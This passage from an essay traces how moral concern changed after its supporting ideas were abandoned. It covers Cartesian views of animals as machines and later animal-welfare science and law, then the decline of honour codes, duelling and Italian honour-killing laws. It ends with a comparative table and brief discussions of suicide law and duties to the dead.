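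In 1637 Descartes proposed two tests for a mind. A machine might pronounce words, as a parrot does, but it could not use them to show what it was thinking. It might do one thing better than any human, as bees do when they build a honeycomb, but it would fail at most other tasks because a mechanism, unlike reason, does not work in every kind of situation.

Descartes's *Correspondence* includes a fuller statement in a February 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More. People believe from childhood that animals think, he wrote, because animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours. But human bodies can move without the mind, as in convulsions, and if craftsmen can build automata, nature can presumably produce better ones. He found it more probable that worms, flies and caterpillars move like machines than that they all have immortal souls. His main reason for doubting that animals think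 was that they express anger, fear and hunger but never use real speech, which he called "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body".

Descartes admitted that he could not prove that animals lack thought, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts. He did not deny them life, which he took to be the heat of the heart, or sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. He said his opinion was kind to human beings because it cleared them of any suspicion of crime when they ate or killed animals. Aquinas had already cleared them on the ground that God made animals for us. Descartes thought nobody could know God's purposes, and his own justification did not depend on them.

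Descartes treated speech as a sign of the rational soul and made feeling depend on that same soul, so an animal's lack of speech became evidence that it felt no pain. An Aristotelian would have concluded only that the animal could not reason. Thomas (2020), in *Animals and Cartesian Consciousness*, examines an early critic, Ignace-Gaston Pardies, who objected that the arguments ruled out intellectual perception in animals but not perception by the senses. Descartes's answer was that even a lesser mind would be immaterial and therefore immortal, and he did not believe that animals had immortal minds. Hatfield thinks this answer can be challenged, because God could perhaps have made minds that only feel. Descartes would then have had to argue that his explanation of animal behaviour was simpler.

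### Whether he thought animals feel pain

Scholars disagree about the letter to More because Descartes seems to allow animals sensation and then to excuse people for killing them as if they had none. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, argues that Descartes never held the "monstrous" thesis that animals are without feeling. Descartes did think that animals were automata without thought, language or self-consciousness. But in the seventeenth century "automaton" meant only a thing that moves itself, and Descartes called the human body a machine too. He also wrote in 1646 that a magpie trained with titbits to say good-day is expressing its hope of eating. Cottingham admits that a world made up only of minds and matter has no place for a magpie's hope, and concludes that Descartes was confused about the difference between being conscious and being aware that one is conscious.

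Harrison (1992) replies in *Descartes on Animals* that Descartes regarded hope and fear in animals as bodily events. When a human being is frightened, the body prepares to run and the soul feels fear, but in a dog only the body's preparation takes place. Sensation need not be conscious either, since sleepwalkers take in some of their surroundings.

The clearest evidence is a June 1640 letter in which Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne that pain exists only in the understanding, and that animals have the outward movements that accompany pain but not pain itself. Hatfield adds that Descartes's remark about crime makes little sense if animals feel. People worried about eating meat would hardly be reassured to learn that animals suffer but do not reflect on it.

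The traditional reading is probably right about what Descartes believed, although he had become less certain by 1649. Harrison calls him "cautiously agnostic", which makes him sound more neutral than he was. Fausto (2018), in *A cadela sem nome de Descartes*, suspects that this caution was convenient, because Descartes needed living animals for his research. In July 1640 he described how the intestines moved in dogs that had been cut open alive. He also had a pet dog, Monsieur Grat, which he sent to a friend in Paris with a female to breed. Harrison takes his affection for the dog as a sign that he did not act on the theory, but a person can be fond of a pet and still dissect other dogs.

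### What his followers did

Nicolas Malebranche, a priest and the best-known of Descartes's followers, is supposed to have kicked a pregnant dog that came to him for comfort. When his visitor, the writer Fontenelle, cried out in pity, Malebranche coldly asked whether he didn't know that the dog felt nothing. The story comes from a memoir of Fontenelle by Nicolas Trublet, in an edition of 1761, more than forty years after Malebranche's death. Fontenelle lived to be 99 and may have told Trublet the story himself, but it could easily have been embellished over the years.

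Malebranche's own books show clearly that he thought animals felt nothing. He had a religious motive that Descartes never mentioned. Animals have never sinned, so if they suffer, God lets innocent creatures suffer. The problem disappears if they can't feel. Harrison finds this argument in nearly every seventeenth-century defender of the theory.

The most widely quoted account of cruelty concerns Port-Royal, a convent near Paris where a group of scholars lived in seclusion. Nicolas Fontaine, who had lived among them, recalled that they beat dogs with indifference and laughed at anyone who pitied the animals. They said a dog's cry was "only the noise of a little spring that had been touched". He said they also nailed animals to boards by the paws and cut them open to see the blood circulate. The blog post *Roger du Plessis gives Antoine Arnaud the What-For* found the same English translation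 of this passage in more than 300 works.

Fontaine's account calls for some care. He wrote his memoirs between 1696 and 1700, some forty years after the debates he describes, according to *Le manuscrit retrouvé des Mémoires de Nicolas Fontaine* (Mengotti-Thouvenin, 1995). They were first printed in 1736, much abridged and from a faulty manuscript. He had also been secretary to Isaac Le Maistre de Sacy, who ridiculed the idea that animals are clocks. But Fontaine had joined Port-Royal in 1644 and knew these men well, and experimenters elsewhere certainly did such things. Some people at Port-Royal probably talked this way, but it is less certain how many did, or whether the theory made them any crueller.

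Fontaine also tells a much less well-known story about the theologian Antoine Arnauld. Arnauld was defending the theory that animals are machines to a nobleman, the seigneur de Liancourt, who had two dogs that turned his kitchen spit on alternate days. One hid when its turn came, so the servants fetched the other, which led them to the attic, found the missing dog and scolded it. Liancourt asked whether these dogs were clocks, and Arnauld could only laugh.

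Experimenters cut up live animals long before Descartes. The Roman physician Galen did it in the second century. Fausto quotes letters by two experimenters who could have used Descartes's theory as an excuse but did not. In 1661 Nicolaus Steno wrote that he tortured dogs with some repugnance, and that he wished the Cartesians would convince him that animals have no souls. In 1664 Robert Hooke told the chemist Robert Boyle that he had cut away a dog's ribs and kept it alive by pumping air into its lungs with bellows. Hooke doubted that he would repeat the experiment, because of "the torture of the creature", but colleagues persuaded him to do so three years later.

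Boyle accepted that his animals suffered and justified his experiments on them on the old ground that other creatures were made for man. John Norris, Descartes's leading English disciple, thought reason favoured the view that animals feel nothing, but he still asked people to treat them kindly because reason might be mistaken.

There is good evidence that Cartesians argued animals did not warrant moral concern, but weaker evidence that this changed how people treated them. Animals already had so little protection that its loss would be hard to detect.

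### Bentham's question

In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in a footnote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. Anyone who bases moral concern on reason must therefore either exclude the baby, as Locke's concept of a person does, or explain why the horse doesn't count.

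Most people, including Hooke and Steno, already believed that animals could suffer. Bentham changed the basis of moral concern, so that animals' suffering became a reason to act. Speech no longer mattered, even as a sign that a creature could suffer, because it can show pain without speaking.

Fausto thinks the question is useless against people who are convinced that human beings are exceptional. It gives them no new facts, but it does make them say what they base the exception on. Bentham himself thought people could eat animals, because a quick death at human hands usually hurts less than a natural one and animals do not dread it in advance, but he objected to tormenting them. In 1822 Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep, though religious campaigners probably did more than Bentham's footnote to bring it about.

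### Huxley's conscious automata

By the 1870s physiologists could show that bodies do a great deal without the mind. In an 1874 lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley described a frog that had lost the front part of its brain. It seemed blind, but if something made it jump, it avoided a book placed in its way.

Huxley compared the frog with a French sergeant who had been shot in the head in battle. Every few weeks the man went into an abnormal state for fifteen to thirty hours. He walked, ate and smoked, but he drank vinegar as readily as water and gave no sign of pain when people stuck pins into him. Once he wrote a letter while his doctor pulled away each sheet of paper. The last sheet had only his signature on it, but he read it over and put in corrections exactly where they belonged on the missing sheets. Huxley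 could not tell whether the man was conscious of any of this, but he thought the frog's case made it reasonable to suppose that he wasn't.

Descartes would have been delighted with such evidence, and Huxley granted that nobody could refute outright his theory that animals are unconscious machines. Huxley rejected it because complex things in nature do not appear suddenly, without simpler forms before them. Animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain that seems to produce consciousness in us, so he thought they probably have a fainter consciousness too. He concluded that animals are conscious machines, and the Spectator reported the distinction that same week.

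Huxley also argued that an animal's consciousness has no effect on what it does, just as a locomotive's steam whistle does not help to drive the engine. If so, behaviour is a doubtful sign of feeling, because the body would behave the same way without feeling. His case for animal feeling therefore depended on the similarity between animals' brains and ours, which was a better marker than speech but still an uncertain one.

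The uncertainty did not trouble Huxley much when he came to the moral question. A mistake could have terrible consequences for domestic animals, so he thought it best to "err on the right side" and treat them as weaker brethren, though he still expected animals to suffer whatever was "needful for the general good". Descartes had faced a similar uncertainty and been pleased that the likelier answer cleared people of guilt, whereas Huxley, like Norris, considered what would happen if he was wrong.

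Huxley's lecture shows that the idea of animals as machines threatened concern for them only when people took it to mean that animals cannot feel. Descartes's argument needed the further premise that matter cannot feel. Anyone who rejected that premise could accept every mechanism physiologists found and still believe that animals feel. Huxley also suggested that humans are conscious automata, and this did not lead people to think that hurting humans was harmless.

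### The Act of 1876 and the silence about feeling

Huxley then sat on a royal commission on animal experiments. One witness, the physiologist Emanuel Klein, said in 1875 that he had no regard at all for his animals' sufferings and used anaesthetics mainly for his own convenience, to keep the animals from biting or scratching him. Klein did not claim that the animals felt nothing. Huxley was appalled, and told Charles Darwin that he would gladly agree to a law that sent such a man to the treadmill.

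The Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 required a licence for any experiment likely to cause pain to a living vertebrate. Experimenters had to use anaesthetics unless a certificate exempted them. The law thus treated an animal's pain as something experimenters had to justify, but it did not limit the number of experiments. Scientists reported a few hundred a year in the late 1870s and several million a year by the 1970s, although many of these were injections or other minor procedures.

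Many psychologists had meanwhile stopped discussing what animals feel. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that psychology should study only behaviour, which anyone can observe, and leave out consciousness. Hatfield counts Descartes's idea of animals as machines among the ancestors of this movement, behaviourism. Descartes had a theory about why animals could not feel, but behaviourists mostly had a rule about what scientists should discuss, and Watson meant it to apply to humans too.

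The rule did more harm to animals than to people, because people could still complain. A scientist who never mentions pain in rats can easily start to act as if they feel none. The philosopher Bernard Rollin, who helped to write American laws on laboratory animals, reported that veterinary schools in the United States taught students to ignore animal pain until the 1980s. This teaching was not based on any discovery that animals felt nothing. When the zoologist Donald Griffin argued in 1976 that animal awareness was a fit subject for science, many of his colleagues disapproved.

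### Declarations and laws

In 2012 a group of neuroscientists meeting in Cambridge declared that humans are not the only animals whose brains can generate consciousness. They included all mammals and birds, and octopuses, whose brains are very different from ours. Their reasoning resembles Huxley's but draws on another century of brain research.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including crabs and insects. It calls ignoring that possibility irresponsible when making decisions that affect an animal. Descartes also told More that the question was open. The signatories differ from him mainly in thinking that the possibility of consciousness is enough to create a duty.

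Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs and lobsters. The government added the invertebrates after a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed some 300 studies. The team looked for signs of sentience that don't require language, such as whether an injured animal tends its wound, avoids pain even when that means giving up something it wants, or behaves differently after a painkiller.

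The Act set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have paid due regard to the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The responsible minister must respond within three months but does not have to change the policy, and the Act does not ban any treatment of animals. A separate law, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering to animals in human care, but Parliament did not extend that protection to lobsters when it recognised them as sentient in 2022.

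In November 2025 the British government published a plan to replace animals in many kinds of scientific testing. An animal welfare strategy for England followed in December, which called boiling live crabs and lobsters unacceptable and promised to move away from cages for hens and from the crates that confine sows while they nurse their piglets. Once in force, these proposals would change practice more than the 2022 Act did.

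### The farms

Farmers and slaughterhouses kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, usually killed at about six weeks old and bred to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Fish farms kill roughly another hundred billion animals a year.

These numbers grew in the same decades that scientists and lawmakers came to accept that animals feel. Growth in the human population and in incomes explains much of the increase, so it does not show that people came to care less about each animal. It does show that most animals can have little protection even when people correctly believe that animals feel and accept Bentham's principle. Hooke's dog was in much the same position. Those who gain from using animals today rarely deny that animals suffer, because the law seldom requires them to stop if they admit it.

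The European Union has recognised animals as sentient beings in its basic treaty since 2009. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose by 2023 an end to caged farming, but it missed the deadline. In the United States, federal law requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle, pigs and sheep before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture does not apply the requirement to poultry. Chickens and turkeys make up well over 90 percent of the land animals that Americans kill for food.

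## Honour: a moral category that no science refuted

Most farmers went on treating animals much as before, even after scientists learned a great deal about what animals feel. Conduct around honour, by contrast, changed without anyone discovering that honour does not exist. In 1800, an English gentleman who ignored a serious insult could lose his friends and, if he was an officer, his career. A century later, people would have laughed at him for demanding a duel.

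### What honour is

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code. The code sets different requirements for a knight, a merchant and a wife, so the respect people can claim depends on their rank or role, and they can lose it. *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes* (Uskul, Cross and Günsoy, 2022) describes honour as a person's worth in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. It is fragile and hard to regain, and one person's disgrace spreads to the whole family.

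*Dignity*, in the modern sense, is a worth that everyone has from birth. *Beyond the Dichotomy* (Lopez, 2024) explains that other people do not confer it, so they cannot take it away. An insult can therefore wrong someone who relies on dignity without reducing their worth, whereas someone who relies on honour loses it when insulted and must get it back, often by force.

*Book Review*, a discussion of Tamler Sommers's *Why Honor Matters*, quotes the philosopher as saying that honour is real only when people recognise it. Honour therefore differs from the soul and the vital force, which were supposed to exist whether or not anyone recognised them. An officer has honour in his regiment if the other officers treat him as having it, and no experiment could show that they are mistaken. Some beliefs that supported honour were factual claims, such as the belief that noble families inherit superior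 qualities. But herders and peasants, who claimed no noble blood, also had strict codes of honour.

### Berger: people came apart from their roles

In a 1970 essay, "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor", the sociologist Peter Berger argued that honour made sense only while people identified themselves with their social roles. A knight was most truly himself when he behaved as a knight should, and an insult to his knighthood was an attack on who he was. In modern life, people changed jobs, towns and classes, and came to think of a role as something like a costume over the real self. To respect that self is to respect a person's dignity, which Berger, in a passage quoted in *Teaching Honor and Dignity*, ties to "the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms".

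Berger noticed that Americans no longer knew what to make of an insult that did no material harm, and that their law gave the victim little help. They tended to think that anyone who minded very much was oversensitive. Berger counted the discovery of dignity, and of the rights that go with it, among the real moral achievements of the modern world, so he did not see the change as simple decline. But he doubted that people could live for long without firm institutions, and expected some form of honour to return with them.

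His theory explains why honour lasted longest among soldiers, aristocrats and the older professions, where a role still took up most of a person's life. It explains the timing less well, because people's attachment to their roles weakened over centuries, while duelling in Britain went from respectable to absurd in about a generation.

### Appiah: honour turned against its own practices

Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) examines the sudden end of duelling in Britain, foot-binding in China and the Atlantic slave trade. As The New York Review of Books summarises his argument, people had long condemned each practice on moral grounds without changing what anyone did, and the practice ended when it became dishonourable.

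His main example of duelling is from 1829. The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of scheming to bring Catholicism into the government, and Wellington challenged him. Wellington's shot went wide, Winchilsea fired into the air, and the earl apologised in writing. Killing a man in a duel was already murder in English law, and the churches had preached against duelling for centuries, so neither the law nor the moral argument was new.

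According to Appiah, the audience for duelling had changed. Duelling had set gentlemen apart, but by this time shopkeepers had begun to fight duels too, and a growing popular press mocked the gentlemen. Francis Bacon had predicted in 1614 that men of good birth would give up duelling once barber-surgeons and butchers took it up. In 1844 the British army revised its rules to say that honourable men apologise for giving offence and accept apologies when offended. The rules still appealed to an officer's honour, but now as a reason not to fight.

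Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, despite imperial attempts to ban the practice. The reformer Kang Youwei mentioned the suffering it caused, but he emphasized what foreigners thought. "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding," he wrote to the emperor, in a memorial that Carnegie Council quotes. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so that a girl with natural feet could still find a husband.

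Appiah's third case is British opposition to slavery. Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture* reports his claim that British workers turned against slavery because they could not take pride in their labour while people associated labour with inferiority.

The reviewer for Carnegie Council objects that Appiah defines honour to include self-respect and a principled code, but his examples often concern only reputation. Kang's letter does read as a concern about reputation. If the reviewer is right, Appiah has shown that people will abandon a cruel practice to avoid embarrassment, which is useful to know but is little evidence of what they think they owe the victims.

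The honour explanation also has rivals. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly women from Chinese villages for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They concluded that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that it died out as factory-made cloth destroyed the value of that work. Few village mothers can have been thinking about foreign opinion. The honour explanation is weakest for slavery, because Quakers and evangelicals led the campaign on openly moral grounds and rebellions by enslaved people made slavery harder to defend.

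Duelling is Appiah's strongest case. It also shows that people can give up the practices attached to a moral category before they stop caring about the category. The gentlemen who stopped duelling cared as much about honour as their fathers had, but they had come to think it required something else.

### Waldron: everyone a duke

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the high standing that came with honour spread to everyone rather than disappearing. The Latin *dignitas* meant the privileges and deference owed to a rank or office, and English lawyers long spoke of the dignity of a king, a bishop or an earl. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, Waldron (2009) proposes that the modern idea of human dignity gives every human being something of the rank once given to nobles. He takes the idea partly from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared modern society to a caste society with a single,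 very high caste.

Waldron gives several examples. An assault on a nobleman used to be a kind of sacrilege, but people now think of anyone's body as inviolable. The saying that an Englishman's home is his castle gives a cottage the protection of a fortress. Chivalry once required captors to treat a captured knight with respect but let them slaughter common soldiers, whereas the Geneva Conventions forbid "humiliating and degrading treatment" of any prisoner.

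Some privileges of rank can't be extended in this way. Nobody would want to give everyone a lord's supposed right to sleep with his tenants' brides. Other privileges change when everyone has them. A nobleman's right to have his voice counted in affairs of state becomes one vote among tens of millions, and people complain that it is worthless.

Waldron can call dignity a high rank even if nobody ranks lower, because it is high compared with how people used to treat commoners, and a right not to be beaten is worth just as much to a person whose neighbours have it too. A harder problem is that nobles could lose their honour, while dignity is supposed to be permanent. Vlastos pointed out that even a convicted criminal keeps first-class citizenship. So if dignity is the successor of rank, it has kept the claim to respect but dropped the comparison with inferiors and the duty to defend one's standing,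 both of which once seemed essential.

Waldron's account also helps to include newborn babies, whom Locke's definition of a person leaves out. He compares children to the heirs of a title, who have a special status because of the rank they will one day hold. This works well for healthy babies but does not obviously work for someone with a profound disability who will never be able to exercise the rank. Waldron grants that such cases need more attention.

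Berger thinks dignity is what people have once their roles are stripped away, while Waldron thinks it is itself a role, which the law now assigns to everyone. In *Replies to Jeremy Waldron* (2009), the philosopher Michael Rosen sympathised with Waldron's project but disputed parts of both his analysis and his history. A Christian tradition of equal worth before God is at least as old as most European titles, so rank cannot be the only source of the modern idea. Waldron thinks the two traditions merged.

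### Honour in Italian law

Under Italy's criminal code of 1930, a man who killed his wife, daughter or sister on discovering her in an "illegitimate carnal relationship", while enraged at the offence to his honour, faced three to seven years in prison. The minimum for ordinary homicide was 21 years. *New and old in the fight against honour-based violence in Italy* (Pecorella and Cardinale, 2025) notes that a wife could in principle claim the same leniency. But in sixteen honour killings that came before the appeal court in Catania between 1952 and 1970, only one of the accused was a wife.

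The code also let a rapist escape punishment by marrying his victim. In 1887, officials justified an earlier version of this rule by calling marriage the greatest reparation a man could make to a woman he had dishonoured. In 1965 a man in Sicily kidnapped and raped seventeen-year-old Franca Viola, expecting her to marry him. She refused, with her father's support, and a court sent the man to prison. Italy legalised divorce in 1970 and made husbands and wives legally equal in 1975.

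Parliament repealed both provisions on 5 August 1981, the date that opens Garlati's history of the honour killing law, *Il delitto per causa d'onore*. Nobody had discovered any new fact about women, families or killing. According to Pecorella and Cardinale, the repealing law itself treated the old excuse as unacceptable because Italian society had changed.

The concerns that honour had held together then went separate ways:

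| Concern under the code of honour | What became of it in Italian law |
|---|---|
| A family's honour in its women's chastity | It lapsed as a legal interest in 1981 |
| Rape as an offence against public morality and decency | A 1996 law made it an offence against personal freedom, based on coercion |
| Leniency for a mother who killed her newborn to save her honour | Since 1981, leniency only for a mother left without material or moral support |
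| An insult to someone's face | It stopped being a crime in 2016, though the victim can still sue |
| Damage to someone's reputation with others | It is still a crime, as defamation |

The change to the law on rape matters most. The law forbids nearly the same act, but it now treats rape as a wrong against the woman rather than her family, and as wrong because she did not consent. Leniency toward a mother who kills her newborn carried over on a new ground. Legislators still thought she deserved some mercy, but they now cited her desperation rather than her shame.

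Judges were slower than Parliament to abandon honour. In a 2002 case reported by Law and Pluralism, Italy's Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantee of "equal social dignity" barred anyone from using custom to excuse violence in the family. Dignity had replaced honour as the principle at stake. But in 2013 the same court considered the case of a father who had tried to suffocate his seventeen-year-old daughter because she had slept with a man of another religion. It ruled that defending family honour, though unacceptable, was not a "trivial" motive, which spared him a heavier sentence. The court took the opposite view two years later. In November 2025 Parliament made femicide a separate crime punishable by life imprisonment.

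Pecorella and Cardinale argue that honour still drives much domestic abuse in Italy. They read 194 judgments that the criminal court in Milan issued in 2022, about half of them against men born in Italy. The Italian men checked their partners' phones, timed their absences and forbade them to work, much as the immigrant men did. But the men rarely mentioned honour, and the judges usually wrote of jealousy. The researchers themselves identified the motive as honour. The judgments show that men still try to control women in the old ways, but not that they still believe they have an honour to protect.

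### Insults in a corridor

The best-known experiments on honour tested white men from the American South. Historians trace the region's code of honour to herders who settled there from the borderlands of Britain. A thief can drive off a herd overnight, and where there is no sheriff to recover it, a reputation for violence is good protection. White men in the South still commit more homicides than white men in the North, but the difference is limited to killings that grow out of arguments and does not extend to those committed during robberies.

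*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) describes three experiments with some 400 white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. An actor bumped into each man in one group in a narrow corridor and called him an "asshole". Men in a control group walked down the corridor undisturbed.

In the first experiment, 65 per cent of the northerners looked more amused than angry, compared with 15 per cent of the southerners. The men then finished a story in which someone tries to kiss another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75 per cent of those who had been insulted wrote a violent or threatening ending, compared with 20 per cent of those who had not. The insult made no significant difference to the northerners' endings.

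The second experiment measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up 79 per cent in insulted southerners and 42 per cent in other southerners. Among northerners, it went up 33 per cent in those who were insulted and 39 per cent in those who were not. Testosterone rose 12 per cent in insulted southerners and 4 to 6 per cent in everyone else.

In the third, a very large man walked straight towards the student down the middle of the corridor. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside at about nine feet, but those who had been insulted kept going until he was about three feet away. The insulted southerners also thought that a witness to the insult would consider them less manly, though they did not rate themselves as less manly. This fits the idea that honour depends on other people's opinions.

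Other results fit less well. Cohen and colleagues predicted that a public insult would have stronger effects than a private one, but on most measures it did not, which is a problem for a theory about reputation. Insulted southerners were also no more eager to prove their toughness by accepting electric shocks, and no more likely to see hostility in ambiguous situations. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) criticises textbooks for leaving out these failures. It describes only the corridor result as statistically clear and reports no known attempt to repeat the experiments.

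Later research supports the general claim more than it supports the particular experiments. Uskul and colleagues cite studies in which Turkish and Dutch-Turkish participants also reacted aggressively to threats to their honour. Lopez scored American states on six indicators of honour culture, including military enlistment, gun laws and executions, and found that the scores predicted rates of homicide and suicide among white people. Kim and Guerzhoy, in *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis* (2024), found that southerners were more likely to hit back at personal attacks online. However, they used a language model to guess where people came from, so they may have counted some people as southerners only because they wrote like southerners.

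### Where honour still governs conduct

Psychologists find strong codes of honour today in much of Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia, as well as in the American South. Uskul and colleagues report that men in India who most wanted to restore their honour tended to say they would slap or disown a daughter who got drunk or had sex before marriage, especially if the neighbours knew. The standard explanation is that such codes arise where people's wealth is easy to steal and the law is too weak to protect it. People in these places need their reputation for protection that Londoners can get from the police. They do not keep their codes because they missed a discovery that the English made in the nineteenth century.

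The explanation is incomplete, because the code can outlive the conditions that produced it. Presumably few of the Michigan students owned cattle, and their families were well off. Employers may help to keep the code alive. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent companies letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a quarrel over honour. Companies in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North.

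Honour therefore shows that changes in law, work and social class can transform a moral category, or dissolve parts of it, without any scientific refutation. Some of the same causes contributed to the decline of belief in witchcraft. Educated people seem to have dropped the belief partly because it had become vulgar, which is also why gentlemen gave up duelling. A concern may therefore fade for other reasons after scientists reject the idea behind it. Showing that the science was responsible also requires evidence that the concern faded faster among people who accepted the new theory than among otherwise similar people who did not.

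## Comparing the cases: what predicted the outcome

We can't predict what will happen to a moral concern just from whether science disproved the idea behind it. Honour changed without any scientific refutation, and people cared about living things as much as ever after scientists gave up the vital force. Six other features might be better predictors.

| Case | What happened to the concern | Could people identify the one harmed without the theory? | Did the successor keep the ground of concern? | Did law or an institution supply a replacement duty? | Who gained and who paid? | Could those affected speak for themselves? | Did practice change before belief? |
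|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witchcraft | Hostility to witches lapsed; concern about killing and fraud remained | A dead child, yes; an offended God, no | No, because disease has no malice | Only for fraud | The accused gained; fortune-tellers paid | Yes, but courts often ignored them | Yes |
| Miasma | Carried over, except for fresh air | Yes | Yes | Yes, through public health boards | Town-dwellers gained; ratepayers paid | Yes, though most had no vote | No |
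| Soul | Carried over, but split | Yes | For responsibility, yes; for equal worth, no | Yes, through courts and declarations of rights | Almost everyone gained; slaveholders had most to lose | Adults, yes; babies, no | Yes, in law and medicine |
| Vital force | Unaffected | Yes | Yes, because the force had never been the ground | Not needed until ventilators | Hardly anyone gained or paid | Only human beings | No |
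| Animals as machines | Withdrawn and restored in theory; only partly restored in practice | The animal, yes; its pain, no | Yes, once scientists accepted that animals feel | Yes, but a weak one | Animals would gain; farmers and consumers would pay | No | No |
| Honour | Family honour lapsed; protection from rape and slander carried over | A raped woman, yes; a dishonoured family, no | Mostly no | Yes | Women gained; husbands and fathers lost a privilege | Yes | Yes |

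These entries are judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them. Most of the cases had more than one outcome because the old category combined several concerns, so a predictor can fail for a case as a whole but work for each concern within it.

### Identifying the harm and keeping the ground

People kept a concern most reliably when they could identify the victim without the discredited theory. A child who dies of cholera is dead whatever people believe causes the disease, and a woman who has been raped has been attacked whatever people believe about family honour. But nobody can identify an offence to God in a pact with the devil, or a stain on a family's name, without accepting the beliefs behind them, and the law stopped dealing with both.

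Witchcraft fits this rule better if we treat the victim and the culprit separately. Otherwise it seems to be an exception, since hostility to witches disappeared even though the dead children were real. People who stopped believing in witchcraft could still identify the child but not the witch, and they went on caring about the child.

Animals are harder to fit into this pattern. Anyone could see a dog, but Descartes's theory was about whether the dog felt pain, so a philosopher could accept that the dog existed and still deny that it was harmed. Fresh air is a different kind of exception. Doctors could identify people with tuberculosis and wanted to protect them, but neglected ventilation because they were wrong about how the disease spread.

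A concern is also more likely to carry over if the new concept preserves the original reason for it, but it can survive without that reason. Germ theory gave people the same reason to keep clean as miasma had, so that concern carried over. The blame attached to witchcraft did not carry over to disease, because blame requires malice and a disease has none. But people went on believing in equal worth after they stopped basing it on souls, and Italian legislators went on punishing rape after they stopped treating it as an offence against decency. People seem to look for a new reason when they badly want to keep a protection.

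### Law, cost, voice and timing

In the cases of miasma, the soul and honour, laws or institutions supplied a replacement duty, and much of the concern carried over. Vital force is an exception, because concern for living things lasted without such help. It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Italian women had campaigned for nearly twenty years before Parliament redefined rape in 1996, so the law was largely a result of their concern. Institutions probably do more to sustain a concern than to create it, since a health board employs inspectors who still have to inspect drains after the theory changes.

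Who stood to lose from a change explains the treatment of animals better than any other factor in the table. It also explains why Virginia's planters could accept that slaves had souls and still keep them as slaves. In both cases, people who would have lost money by acting on a belief held it but did not act on it. Sewers were expensive too, but the ratepayers who paid for them had to live with the same river as everyone else. Italy's honour law is an exception, because a Parliament made up mostly of men abolished a privilege that belonged mostly to men. But few of them can have expected to use it, so they lost little by giving it up.

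Whether those affected can speak for themselves matters less than one might expect. The honour and animal cases do fit that expectation, since Franca Viola could refuse to marry her rapist and a hen can't speak for itself. But newborn babies can't speak either, and they have some of the strongest protection there is. Enslaved people spoke for themselves for generations, and their owners ignored them. It may matter more whether someone with influence will speak on a being's behalf, as parents usually do for a baby.

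In both the witchcraft case and the courts' treatment of responsibility, practice changed before belief did. The moral concern lapsed in the witchcraft case but carried over in the courts, so the order of events is a poor predictor of the outcome. The order does help rule out causes, because a change in belief can't explain a change in practice that came before it.

Two of the six features seem worth testing further. Whether people can identify who is harmed without relying on the theory predicts fairly well whether they go on recognising a concern. How much they would have to give up to act on the concern predicts whether they do so.

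### Suicide: from crime to illness

English law once treated suicide as self-murder. If a coroner's jury found that someone had killed himself while sane, the crown could take his goods, and by custom the parish buried him at a crossroads with a stake through his body. Clergymen taught that suicide was a grave offence against God and that the devil tempted people to it.

Anyone can see that a person has died, so concern about the death should have survived the loss of these beliefs, while concern about the offence against God should have disappeared. Under the old law, the widow and children lost the family's property. The jurors were often their neighbours, so we would expect them to avoid a verdict that ruined the family.

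In *Sleepless Souls* (1990), the historians Michael MacDonald and Terence Murphy show that juries in the sixteenth century almost always found that people who killed themselves had been sane, but by the late eighteenth century almost always found that they had been insane. Doctors had little influence on this change, and the jurors had no new evidence about the minds of the dead. Parliament ended crossroads burial in 1823 and the forfeiture of goods in 1870, but suicide remained a crime until 1961.

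Both predictions hold. Blame for suicide lapsed and the effort to prevent it grew, although both had been directed at the same person. The Suicide Act 1961 itself kept it a crime to help someone else to die. As with witchcraft, jurors and judges applied the law more leniently long before Parliament changed it.

### Duties to gods and the dead

People once had practical duties to their gods. *The Narrowing Circle* retells a story from Herodotus in which the god Pan meets a messenger on the road and complains that Athens has neglected him. The messenger tells the city, and the Athenians make amends. Nobody can identify a neglected god without believing in gods, so we would expect these duties to lapse along with the belief, and in most of Europe they have.

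The dead are a more useful test, because anyone can see a grave or read a will, but only a believer can identify a soul in purgatory. In 1379, William of Wykeham, the Bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, largely so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed and everyone else had to go. The essay quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reported that it had only one chaplain and no clerks, and said just two prayers a year for Wykeham. The choir was flourishing, presumably because living people enjoy it.

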